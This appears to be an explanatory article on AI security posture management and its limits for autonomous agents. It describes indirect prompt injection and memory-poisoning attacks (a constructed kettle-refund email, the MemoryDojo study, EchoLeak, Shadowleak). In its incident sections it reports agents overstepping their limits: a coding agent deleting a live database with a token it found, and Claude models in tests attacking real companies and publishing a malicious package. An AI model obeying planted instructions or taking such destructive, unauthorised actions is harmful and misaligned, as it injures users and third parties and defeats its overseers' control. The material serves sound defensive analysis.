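# AI security posture management and its limits for autonomous agents

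## What security posture management is and what an AI agent adds

AI security posture management (AISPM or AI-SPM) is the continuous work of finding an organisation's AI systems, checking whether they are set up securely, and fixing what is not. It grew out of similar work on cloud services and uses the same method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *security posture* broadly, as the status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, along with the people, hardware, software and policies that defend them. Posture management mostly deals with the narrower matter of how a system is set up: its configuration, its exposure to outsiders, the access rights that people and programs hold over it, and its known weaknesses.

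### The cycle

Suppose a company keeps files in a cloud storage account that accepts connections from any internet address. Nobody has attacked it yet, and perhaps nobody remembers creating it. Posture management means finding that account and restricting access to it before an attacker finds it.

Posture management runs in a cycle. Software lists what exists, compares each item with a baseline (a written set of secure settings), and ranks the items that fall short. People or scripts fix them in roughly that order, and the software checks again. Microsoft Defender for Cloud does this across the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds. According to its documentation, one rule in its baseline requires storage accounts to restrict network access. The product keeps comparing accounts with that rule, marks the ones that break it as noncompliant, and recommends steps to repair them. Its ranking depends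 on how exposed the item is, how sensitive the data is, how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and how far the attacker could then move into other systems. Some tools only issue alerts, while others make the repair automatically, according to TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)*. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026), a framework for testing AI on posture work, divides the task into nearly the same steps, from assessment through ranking, recommendation and repair to a check afterwards.

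The check must be repeated because settings change over time. In CIO Africa's *Posture management*, an article on the early cloud tools, Rajiv Gupta of the security firm McAfee describes developers who start new servers, open network ports and collect extra privileges. Changes like these can cause a system that passed one check to fail a later one, even if nobody has attacked it.

The practice predates the cloud tools. NIST's *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (2011) laid out a similar routine for US federal agencies, in which "continuous" means only often enough to support decisions about risk. NIST also counts accepting a risk as a legitimate response to a finding, so an open item on the list has not necessarily been neglected.

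Posture management does not detect an attack in progress. Attack detection relies on telemetry, the running record of logins, connections and file reads, which Engelberg and colleagues keep separate from the configuration and access data used to answer posture questions. An open storage account is a posture finding even if nobody touches it, but detecting a stranger copying its contents takes telemetry. An intruder who uses a stolen password to enter an account whose settings all meet the baseline produces no posture finding. *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, places posture management under "proactive security", separate from "runtime protection". A single product can still do both. According to CIO Africa, the food company Land O'Lakes used one package to find configuration errors and to alert staff to suspicious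 access.

### From cloud settings to AI systems

Cloud posture management arose because customers configure much of the cloud themselves and make mistakes. The provider secures the underlying infrastructure, but the customer decides who may read which file. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) called misconfiguration the most prevalent cloud weakness and rated the skill an attacker needs to exploit it as low. In one of its cases, from May 2017, a large defence contractor left sensitive data from a US intelligence agency in publicly accessible storage, along with login credentials. CIO Africa's leading example is from 2019, when a former Amazon employee got into the cloud systems of the bank Capital One through a misconfigured firewall and copied data out.

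Gartner, the research firm that coined the term "cloud security posture management", predicted that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025. Gartner (2026) still traces most cloud incidents to users' configuration and identity errors.

Correct settings do not help much if nobody knows what the files contain. If an analyst copies a table of customer addresses into a test folder, the folder's settings may be right for test data but not for customer addresses. Data security posture management, a category Gartner introduced in 2022, starts from the data rather than the settings. IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* describes a technology that looks for sensitive data across cloud services and assesses how vulnerable it is. Gartner's definition, reprinted in Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management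 Category* (2022), also covers who has access to the data and how they have used it.

Identity security posture management covers accounts. Towers (2025), in *Identity Security Posture Management*, describes accounts left behind by former employees, access rights that accumulate beyond what is needed, and logins without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. Among the millions of human identities behind Towers's figures, 13% of users had not turned on multi-factor authentication. Programs, including AI agents, also have accounts, and Towers counts program accounts as identities that need the same care.

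AISPM applies the cycle to AI systems. The first products were on sale by late 2023, when SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) disputed one vendor's claim to be first. Part of the risk is again misconfiguration. The rest is "shadow AI", AI systems that staff set up without the security department's knowledge. According to chrisjeffreyuk, many organisations let employees build with AI before they had rules in place and now have to assess the results after the fact. Microsoft sells AISPM as part of cloud posture management. Its *AI security posture management* describes similar steps: discover the AI workloads, recommend repairs, and trace attack paths, the chains of weaknesses and access rights that an intruder could use to get from an entry point to something valuable.

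### An agent and its account

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is any outside software the model can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Some products that vendors sell as agents don't fit this definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. It calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the path in code.

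The support agent is a constructed example; no real company supplied its figures. It handles 200 customer tickets a day through one service account with 20 connected tools. The job needs five of them:

- read customer email
- look up any of 40,000 customer records
- fetch web pages
- refund up to $500
- send email

The other 15 play no part in the work, and the agent can call them all the same.

A service account is an account for a program, such as a nightly backup job, instead of a person. After logging in, the program usually carries an access token, a string of characters it attaches to each request to prove what it may do. If the support agent's mail tool holds a token for the company mailbox, anyone who copies it can send mail as the company until the token expires. Podala Narasimha (2026) therefore prefers short-lived tokens to permanent keys in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*,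 a security design for agents that run on clusters of machines.

Least privilege is the rule that an account should have only the rights its work requires. Under this rule, a bookkeeper's login might open the invoices but not the personnel files. The support agent's account breaks the rule because it has four times as many tools as the job needs.

### The loop, step by step

Say a customer writes in about a broken kettle and wants the money back.

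1. The program around the model assembles the context, which is the text the model works from. It holds the goal, the ticket and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a tool call. This is one request to outside software, made up of the tool's name and its arguments: here, the record lookup and the customer's email address.
3. The program runs the call with the rights of the service account. The model only ever produces text, so every effect on the outside world happens at this step.
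4. The program adds the result, in this case the customer's record, to the context.
5. The model works from the longer context and writes the next call, perhaps a $40 refund and after that an email to the customer. When it judges that it has met the goal, it stops.

Podala Narasimha describes the same loop and singles out three properties that matter for security. Tool results go back into the context, the model chooses tools and arguments at runtime, and memory can carry text from one session into later ones.

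Because results go back into the context, anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try to steer the agent. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Suppose the kettle email ends with a line telling support staff to look up ten other customers before replying and to send their details to an outside address. A human clerk would see an odd request from a stranger, but the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's words as a single stretch of text and does not reliably tell them apart. Ordinary software has less trouble because a program that files a complaint does not treat the complaint's text as instructions. In the computing clusters that Podala Narasimha discusses, attackers can hide instructions in log entries, incident tickets and even the descriptions of the tools themselves.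 An attacker can reach the support agent without breaking into any system, by emailing the address that the company gives its customers.

Reviewers can read the code of an ordinary refund program and see when it pays and how much. The support agent chooses its tools freely, and no such code determines its decisions, which depend on the model, its instructions and whatever entered the context that day. A reviewer can establish beforehand only the range of possible actions, which is wide. If the agent issued one maximum refund on each of the 200 tickets, it would pay out $100,000 in a day without exceeding the $500 limit on any refund. This could happen without an attacker, since Podala Narasimha includes plain model error among the causes of harmful actions.

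Memory prolongs the problem. Many agents keep notes between sessions because context length is limited and each new session starts with a fresh context. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an attacker writes an email that makes it look as if the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store this as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the context.

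To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted a single instruction in a tool result during the first task, then let ordinary work continue, and repeated the test with five memory systems. In the basic runs, four of the five systems stored some version of the planted text nearly every time. The agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. With the system that had the 46% rate, the agent obeyed immediately in only 25% of runs, so in at least a fifth of runs it did not follow the instruction in the session where it read it but did so later.

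These laboratory rates vary considerably with the conditions. When the researchers tuned the wording of the planted text to each memory system, they rose to between 30% and 71%. The attack was weaker when the memory already held about fifty ordinary conversations. The agent then never acted on the text in a later session with one system, but still did so in 45% of runs with another.

Businesses already try to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or something similar. Companies usually delivered these prompts through a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. The route differs from that of the invoice email because the user clicks the button, the link fills in the prompt, and the assistant receives it as the user's own request. Microsoft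 gives no success rate. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot.

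## What AISPM checks in models, data and cloud services

The first AISPM products covered a model in a company's cloud account and the data and servers around it, a simpler system than the support agent. Wiz, a cloud security company, announced one of the earliest in November 2023. By its own analysis, more than 62% of organisations were already using at least one AI cloud service. The product inventoried AI services, provided rules for configuring them, searched for sensitive training data and analysed attack paths. SiliconANGLE reported the launch on 16 November and named Datadog, Radiant Security, Palo Alto Networks and Orca Security among the companies already expanding their tools in the same direction. In May 2024, *Secure your AI applications from code to runtime* (Shiran_H, 2024) announced Microsoft's version, which had much the same functions.

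### Inventory

An AISPM tool needs an inventory first, because its rules can't test a service that hasn't been listed. Wiz builds the inventory without installing software on the customer's machines, an approach called "agentless". The "agent" in this term is a small monitoring program, not an AI agent. Usually, the customer gives the security tool an account with read access to its cloud. The tool then queries the cloud provider's management interface for every AI service the customer runs and the settings of each.

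This method is well suited to finding shadow AI. If a data scientist starts a server on Google's cloud without telling anyone, Google still has to keep a record of the server to run it and charge for it, so the tool finds it the next time it reads the interface. Wiz's inventory covers AI services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as the AI libraries that developers have built into their programs. Security staff can mark each technology as approved, unwanted or unreviewed. Vendors call this kind of inventory an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM). It lists the models, data, libraries, services and tools that make up an AI system.

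Microsoft's tool also checks software before it runs. According to Microsoft's documentation, it scans code repositories and container images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything the program needs, for vulnerabilities in common AI libraries such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and LangChain. Shiran_H shows a search that finds containers already running on three clouds with vulnerable versions of such libraries.

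AISPM only covers services that the vendor's tool supports. Microsoft's documentation initially listed Azure OpenAI, Azure Machine Learning and Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft later added its own Foundry platform and, in preview, Google's Vertex AI. It left out Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little or no code, on the grounds that Copilot Studio belongs to Microsoft 365 and that two other Microsoft security products cover it. A customer who relied only on the AISPM inventory would not have seen agents built with Copilot Studio.

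A list of AI models and tools also doesn't show which ones are in use. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* (2025), most companies try dozens before choosing a few, and many of the unused ones stay deployed. The company's product now counts calls to each model in the cloud provider's logs and marks a model as inactive after 30 days without one. An inactive model can still be attacked, and deleting it has little downside.

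### Configuration rules

Each configuration rule tests one setting on one kind of asset. Wiz gave two examples at its launch. One rule flags unencrypted endpoints in SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models. An endpoint is the address where other programs send input to a model and get its answers. The other rule flags notebooks with a public internet address in Vertex AI Workbench. A notebook is a web page where data scientists write and run code, and its server often has access to a lot of data. A public address lets anyone on the internet try to connect to that server.

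Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the exact test behind each of its own rules. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for SageMaker AI* includes these four:

| Requirement | Setting that fails | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks have no direct internet access | `DirectInternetAccess` is enabled | High | Delete the notebook and create it again with direct access disabled |
| Notebook users have no root access (full administrator rights) | Root access is on | High | Turn root access off |
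| Hosted models have network isolation | `EnableNetworkIsolation` is False | Medium | Set it to True when creating the model |
| Live endpoints run on more than one server | The initial count is 1 | Medium | Raise the count |

A notebook created outside a private network has direct internet access by default, so a data scientist can break the first rule without changing any settings. Fixing this is harder than it looks, because AWS does not allow the setting to be changed after the notebook is created. The company also can't simply disconnect the notebook, since training or hosting a model from it requires an internet connection. AWS recommends routing that traffic through the company's private network. The rule about the number of servers guards against outages rather than theft.

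In August 2025 AWS renamed its rule on network isolation. The old title said models should "block inbound traffic", while the new one reflects that the rule only checks the value of one parameter. A model passes if that value is right, and AWS does not test the isolation by trying to connect to the model.

Some rules apply before a service exists. Many companies describe their cloud systems in text files, a practice known as infrastructure as code, and the cloud provider creates the servers and services from those files. An error in a file becomes an error in every system that someone creates from it. Microsoft documents four checks on such files for its Azure AI services:

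- Use private endpoints, which give the service an address inside the company's own network.
- Restrict endpoints, so that only networks on an approved list can connect.
- Use a managed identity, an account whose credentials Azure creates and renews, so that no programmer has to write a password into the code.
- Use identity-based authentication, so that each caller logs in under its own account instead of presenting a key that many callers share.

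The two network checks limit where a request can come from and the two identity checks limit who can make it, but none of the four covers the content of the request.

Following a rule can have drawbacks. Microsoft recommends disabling shared keys for its AI services, but Azure OpenAI Studio, which developers use for building and testing, stops working without them. Another Microsoft rule asks customers to encrypt data with keys they control. Microsoft leaves this rule off by default and advises turning it on only where regulation or strict company policy requires such keys, since the data is already encrypted with Microsoft's keys.

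### Sensitive training data

Wiz's product extends data security posture management to AI by looking for sensitive data in the files that companies use to train models. Such tools typically open a sample of the files, search for patterns such as card numbers or passwords, and label the data store based on what they find. They can then link the label to the models that use the store.

Training data needs protection against both leaks and tampering. Anyone with read access can copy it, and a model trained on it may repeat parts of it to users. An attacker who can write to the data can change what the model learns, which is known as data poisoning.

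Wiz's launch announcement illustrated the risk with a case that its researchers had published two months earlier. Microsoft's AI researchers had released image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a download link. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which opens Azure storage to anyone who has the link. The person who creates a token can limit it to a single file, to read-only access and to a few hours, but this one covered the whole storage account and let the holder overwrite and delete files. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

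The first version of the token went onto GitHub in July 2020 and expired in October 2021. The next day someone extended it to 2051. Wiz found it in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days after Wiz's report. During those years an attacker could have read the files and also put malicious code into the models, which were in a format that can run code when a program loads them. Other researchers might then have downloaded the altered models. Neither company reports that an attacker did this. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, although the passwords that Wiz found included some for Microsoft services.

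Two of the four functions would have missed the exposure in this case, although the launch announcement cites it. An inventory would have correctly listed the storage account as private. An employee created the token in a browser and Azure kept no record of it, so attack path analysis would have found no connection from the internet to the files. A search for sensitive data could have found the passwords stored beside models meant for the public. A configuration rule could also have helped by checking which accounts permit such tokens, as Wiz recommends.

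Searching public code for leaked credentials is a more direct way to find a link like this. Microsoft was already doing so, and its scanner had detected the link, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. It has since fixed the cause and expanded a related check, which GitHub runs on all public code, to cover any token that grants excessive rights or lasts too long.

### An attack path, edge by edge

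Attack path analysis connects findings that may look minor on their own. The software builds a graph of assets, such as servers, accounts and data stores, and links one asset to another if an intruder at the first can get to the second. It then searches for a chain of links from an asset outsiders can reach to a valuable one. Wiz's graph uses information about vulnerabilities, identities, internet exposure, data, misconfigurations, leaked credentials and malware.

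Wiz's example at launch was a Vertex AI notebook on a Google server that had exploitable vulnerabilities and access to sensitive data. With some ordinary details filled in, the path looks like this:

1. The notebook server has a public address, so a stranger on the internet can connect to it.
2. The server runs software with a known flaw, which lets the stranger run code on it.
3. Code on the server can obtain an access token for the server's service account, because the notebook's own programs need one to do their work.
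4. The service account has the right to read a storage bucket of training data that includes customer records.

A vulnerability scanner would report the flaw, perhaps among hundreds of others. An access review would show that the account can read the bucket, which may be what the data scientists asked for. The path shows why this flaw should come first.

Removing any one of the four edges breaks this path, but other paths may run through the same server. Suppose an intruder has already taken over a neighbouring machine inside the company's network. Suppose also that a thief has the password of a data scientist who can log in to the notebook through Google's ordinary sign-in page, but whose own account cannot read the bucket. The possible repairs then differ in how much they achieve:

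| Who is trying to reach the records | Remove the public address | Patch the flaw | Withdraw the account's right to read the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on the internet | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An intruder on a neighbouring machine | Still gets through | Blocked | Blocked |
| A thief with the data scientist's password | Still gets through | Still gets through | Blocked |

Removing the notebook's permission to read the bucket is the one repair that breaks all three paths, because they all end with that step. It will still work if someone later finds another flaw in the server. An intruder could still take over the notebook and do damage there, but couldn't use it to reach the customer records. If the notebook needs training data, the company can give it a copy with those records removed.

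For a model hosted on SageMaker, network isolation removes a different connection that an attacker could use. According to AWS, the setting blocks all network calls to and from the model's container and keeps AWS credentials out of it, so an intruder who ran code in the container would find no credentials to use.

Microsoft's examples apply the same logic to other targets. Shiran_H describes a vulnerable server with access to a data store that an AI application uses for grounding, which means looking up company documents to answer questions. An intruder could change the documents and thereby change the answers. In another example, a vulnerable server on Microsoft's cloud has access to an Amazon account with an active Bedrock service. Separate teams looking after each cloud could easily miss that path.

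### From models to agents

Microsoft's published lists of checks show fairly exactly what the early products protected. In August 2024 Microsoft's *AI security recommendations* had 17 entries. Nine restricted network access, four required logs, two replaced shared keys with proper logins, one dealt with encryption and one with software updates. All 17 applied to the services that store data and train or run models, and none examined a model file or mentioned an agent. The support agent could have met all 17 with its 15 unneeded tools still connected.

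By April 2026 Microsoft had expanded the list to 38 entries, eight of them about agents. Two of these concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. One flags an agent whose MCP connection has no list of allowed tools. The other flags an agent that is open to indirect prompt injection and can act through MCP tools without a person's approval. Microsoft rates that one High, a rating it gives to only five of the 38. In 2024 Shiran_H had assigned prompt injection to runtime alerts, which respond to an attack in progress. The newer rules check beforehand for settings that would make such an attack more harmful. The list now also covers model files, which Microsoft scans for malware and for the kind of hidden code an attacker could have planted in the 38-terabyte case.

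The large vendors publicly turned to AI agents in November 2025. On 5 November, Palo Alto Networks wrote that "no major" cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) had until then offered a dedicated view of AI agents. A CNAPP combines posture management with other cloud security tools. The company's new view lists each agent's models, tools, associated cloud resources and agents, and any access to sensitive data. It also flags agents with excessive permissions, and people who could use an agent to reach systems they cannot access directly.

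A competitor's announcement from the same week makes the "no major" claim doubtful. At its first user conference, held in New York from 3 to 5 November, Wiz (2025) announced, among other things, posture management for AI agents, already available to all customers. Wiz says its "Agent Inventory View" shows agents with their models, tools and data. Palo Alto Networks may have been right about the years before, but it led Wiz by a few days at most, if at all. At its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2025) then announced a preview of posture management for agents built on Foundry. Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025), from 18 November, described a related product for assessing the posture of agents from many suppliers.

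Several vendors have claimed to be first in this market. Wiz did so in 2023, and Microsoft did so six months later in slightly different words. In December 2025 Veza (2025), an identity security company, launched what it called the first "purpose-built" platform for AISPM. These claims are weak evidence of who was first, but together with the change in Microsoft's list, the announcements date the move to agents to late 2025, about two years after the first products.

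### Disagreement over the term

Veza could claim to be first so late partly because vendors disagree on what AISPM is. Companies that already sold cloud security tend to describe it as an extension of their existing products. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* presents it as an emerging category that deals with the risks of AI models, using elements of data posture management, cloud posture management and tools that control cloud access rights. The company's current documentation keeps this approach and adds agents to the list of assets, alongside models, training datasets and endpoints.

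Other vendors define AISPM in terms of agents from the start. Obsidian Security's *What Is AISPM?* describes monitoring, governing and protecting autonomous AI systems. In *What Is AI Security Posture Management*, written for the agent security company Zenity, Wise accepts that early descriptions centred on models and their cloud infrastructure but considers them too narrow. In Wise's view, a product that checks only infrastructure settings is doing cloud posture management under another name. In Wise's example of a badly configured storage bucket, cloud posture management finds the bad setting, and data posture management finds the personal data inside. AISPM finds that an agent can read the bucket, that the agent's instructions do not limit what it may do with the data, and that it has a connection to an outside service.

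Permit.io, which makes access-control software, goes further in *AI Security Posture Management (AISPM)*, calling the practice "a new model entirely" rather than cloud or data posture management applied to AI. Its version of AISPM filters what goes into the model, limits what the model can retrieve, controls its outside actions and checks its answers while the agent is working. Permit.io considers periodic reviews of settings insufficient because an agent can do something harmful between reviews.

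Onyx Security's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)*, updated in August 2026, calls the label contested. Onyx includes agents in AISPM, as Permit.io does, and says products should assess how much an agent can decide alone, which tools it can use and how much damage it could do. But it describes AISPM as "assessment rather than enforcement" and leaves stopping an action in progress to a separate function. It therefore disagrees with Permit.io about when AISPM operates.

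These definitions closely match the vendors' products. The cloud security companies define AISPM as an extension of cloud security, Veza emphasises identities and access, and Permit.io emphasises permission checks. Onyx's distinction between assessing and enforcing is closest to how security people use "posture" elsewhere, to mean how a system is set up. In that sense, an agent's tools and permissions are part of its posture, just as a server's network address is part of the server's, while blocking a particular refund is enforcement, even if the same product does both. Onyx advises buyers to pay little attention to the label and to ask a vendor which assets its product finds and where, which properties it scores, whether it ranks the results, and whether anything then acts on them.

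## Where those checks stop when the system acts

The rules that Microsoft and its competitors have added for agents still check settings before the agent does any work. Shahar Tal argues in *Why AISPM Isn’t Enough for the Agentic Era* (2026), a column that SC Media also carried, that most of an agent's risk appears once it starts acting. Tal is co-founder and chief executive of Cyata, which sells a product to address this gap.

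### Tal's argument

Tal writes that posture tools assess "configurations at rest, not decisions in flight". In Tal's example, an agent opens a customer database, pulls data from a billing platform, adds internal analytics and sends the result to an outside service, all within seconds. The agent may be allowed to take each step, but the combination causes harm, and the agent may have finished by the time an alert goes off.

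The support agent has the same problem. Suppose the company removes the 15 tools the job doesn't need. A check on the agent's tools would then find nothing wrong, but the kettle email could still do its damage, because the agent can read the email, look up ten customers and send a message with the five tools that remain.

Tal also points to short-lived agents. A program can start an agent for one task, lend it credentials and shut it down a minute later. An inventory that runs once a day may never list that agent, and the logs may show only the account it borrowed. The company then can't say how many agents it has, what they can reach or which of their actions anyone authorised.

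Tal concludes from this that agents are a new kind of actor and that existing frameworks "cannot stretch to accommodate" them. Tal proposes agentic security posture management (agentic SPM), which would find agents as they start, give each one a lasting identity, judge actions and chains of tools before they run, and record the decisions.

Cyata calls its product the first agentic SPM platform. Check Point, a larger security company, bought Cyata in the first quarter of 2026. CRN's *Check Point Acquires Three Startups For AI Security, MSP Expansion* reports that Check Point described the technology mainly as a way to discover agents and provide "context, configuration and risk". That is close to what cloud security vendors already call posture management.

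Part of the argument depends on whether posture management includes enforcement, which the vendors disagree about. Tal's description of AISPM as centred on models, datasets, prompts and retrieval was also somewhat out of date by February 2026, because Wiz and Palo Alto Networks had extended their products to agents three months earlier. Two claims are still worth testing, a modest one that some harm becomes visible only when an agent acts, and a strong one that companies' existing controls over settings, accounts and permissions are inadequate for agents.

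Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. For each, the question is which of these checks would have revealed the weakness in time or stopped the harm:

- an inventory of AI systems, their connections and their credentials
- a configuration check
- a permission check, which compares what an account or token can do with what the job needs
- an action check, which decides outside the model, before a tool call runs, whether to allow it, block it, change it or ask a person

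### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security built an attack on it that needed only one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee a message whose hidden instructions look like ordinary business text. If the employee later asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the message along with internal documents, Copilot follows the instructions. It writes confidential details into its answer in a form that makes the employee's own software send them to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

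Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no use of the flaw against customers.

An inventory would have listed Copilot as a product the company had bought on purpose. A permission check would have found that Copilot could read what the employee could read, as intended. Microsoft had also installed three relevant safeguards: a classifier that screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sources for web content. The attack got past all three. Because they were all on, a configuration check would still have passed the system,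 much as the AWS rule on network isolation passes a model without testing the connection.

This fits Tal's argument about sequences fairly well, since Copilot is meant to read mail, read files and write answers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks become possible whenever a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can supply, and can send data out. A reviewer could still have noticed that combination in Copilot before anyone wrote the email, although not by checking one setting at a time.

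An action check on everything that left the system might have stopped the leak, but Microsoft's link filter was roughly such a check, and it failed. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's fixes also included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Copilot may miss relevant mail when the option is on, but it is an ordinary setting that a configuration rule can test.

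Copilot could not send email by itself, so EchoLeak is a borderline case of an agent acting. Shadowleak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, is a clearer one. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to a Gmail inbox and could browse the web. A planted email could make the agent collect sensitive messages and send them to an outside address. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the customer's own network records might not have shown the request. In such a case, only the provider can check the action. The provider fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and again there is no public evidence of victims.

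### Stolen Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let them connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another with a token instead of a password.

Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat intelligence group concluded that the intruders mainly wanted credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys that people had pasted into the records (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The intruders also read email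 in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025). On 17 August the thieves exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own access tokens in that text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare heard about the theft only on 23 August.

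The thieves in this attack used the tokens directly, without any model making a decision, so an action check built into the chat agent would have had nothing to examine. The support agent's own tokens carry the same risk.

The best evidence on what would have worked comes from Okta, an identity software vendor that was also a target. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says its controls protected the company again when attackers later compromised another supplier. Okta is praising its own practice, but Cloudflare, which had lost data, recommends the same restriction, along with least privilege and replacing credentials frequently. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that many companies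 do without the restriction because setting it up is laborious manual work and needs help from every supplier involved.

Another Okta post with the same main title, *The Salesloft incident* (2025), argues that companies with a full view of their connected applications could have found the risk beforehand. Okta also sells a product for that. Cloudflare knew it used Drift, so an inventory would have helped only if it had led someone to ask what the token could read and where it could be used from.

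### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live production database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the account by PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway one request. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

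The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

Both companies agree that the token was too powerful. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where these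 tokens work and does not mention limits on which operations they allow. A token for PocketOS's live project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database.

A permission check would have flagged a domain token that could delete data, but only if the check covered that token. An agent on a developer's computer can use any credential it finds there. Nobody had given this token to the agent, so a list of the rights that people had deliberately assigned to Cursor would have missed it. A search for credentials stored in files would have been a better start.

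Two aspects of Railway's configuration made the mistake much more damaging. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and it deleted volumes immediately when the request came through its API, although deletions through its website took effect only after 48 hours. Railway has since extended the delay to API requests. The delay leaves two days to undo an agent's bad decision, so no one has to recognise the decision as bad before the agent acts.

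An action check could have stopped this deletion without analyzing a long sequence of actions, because the last request was plainly destructive on its own. The difficulty is where to put the check. Crane cites Cursor documentation that advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, but neither prevented the deletion. Written rules only add text to the model's input, whereas Railway's interface receives every deletion request, whichever program sends it. Crane wants a confirmation there that an agent cannot complete by itself.

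### Claude models outside their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, and in September Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

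- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of software for the programming language Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. With credentials from one of them, the model got into a security company's database.
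- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. A configuration check that tried to reach an outside address from the test machine could easily have revealed the open connection. Reading the documentation would not have been enough, because both companies believed the connection was closed. The individual runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching the network logs would also have had time to step in, unlike with Tal's agent, which finishes within seconds.

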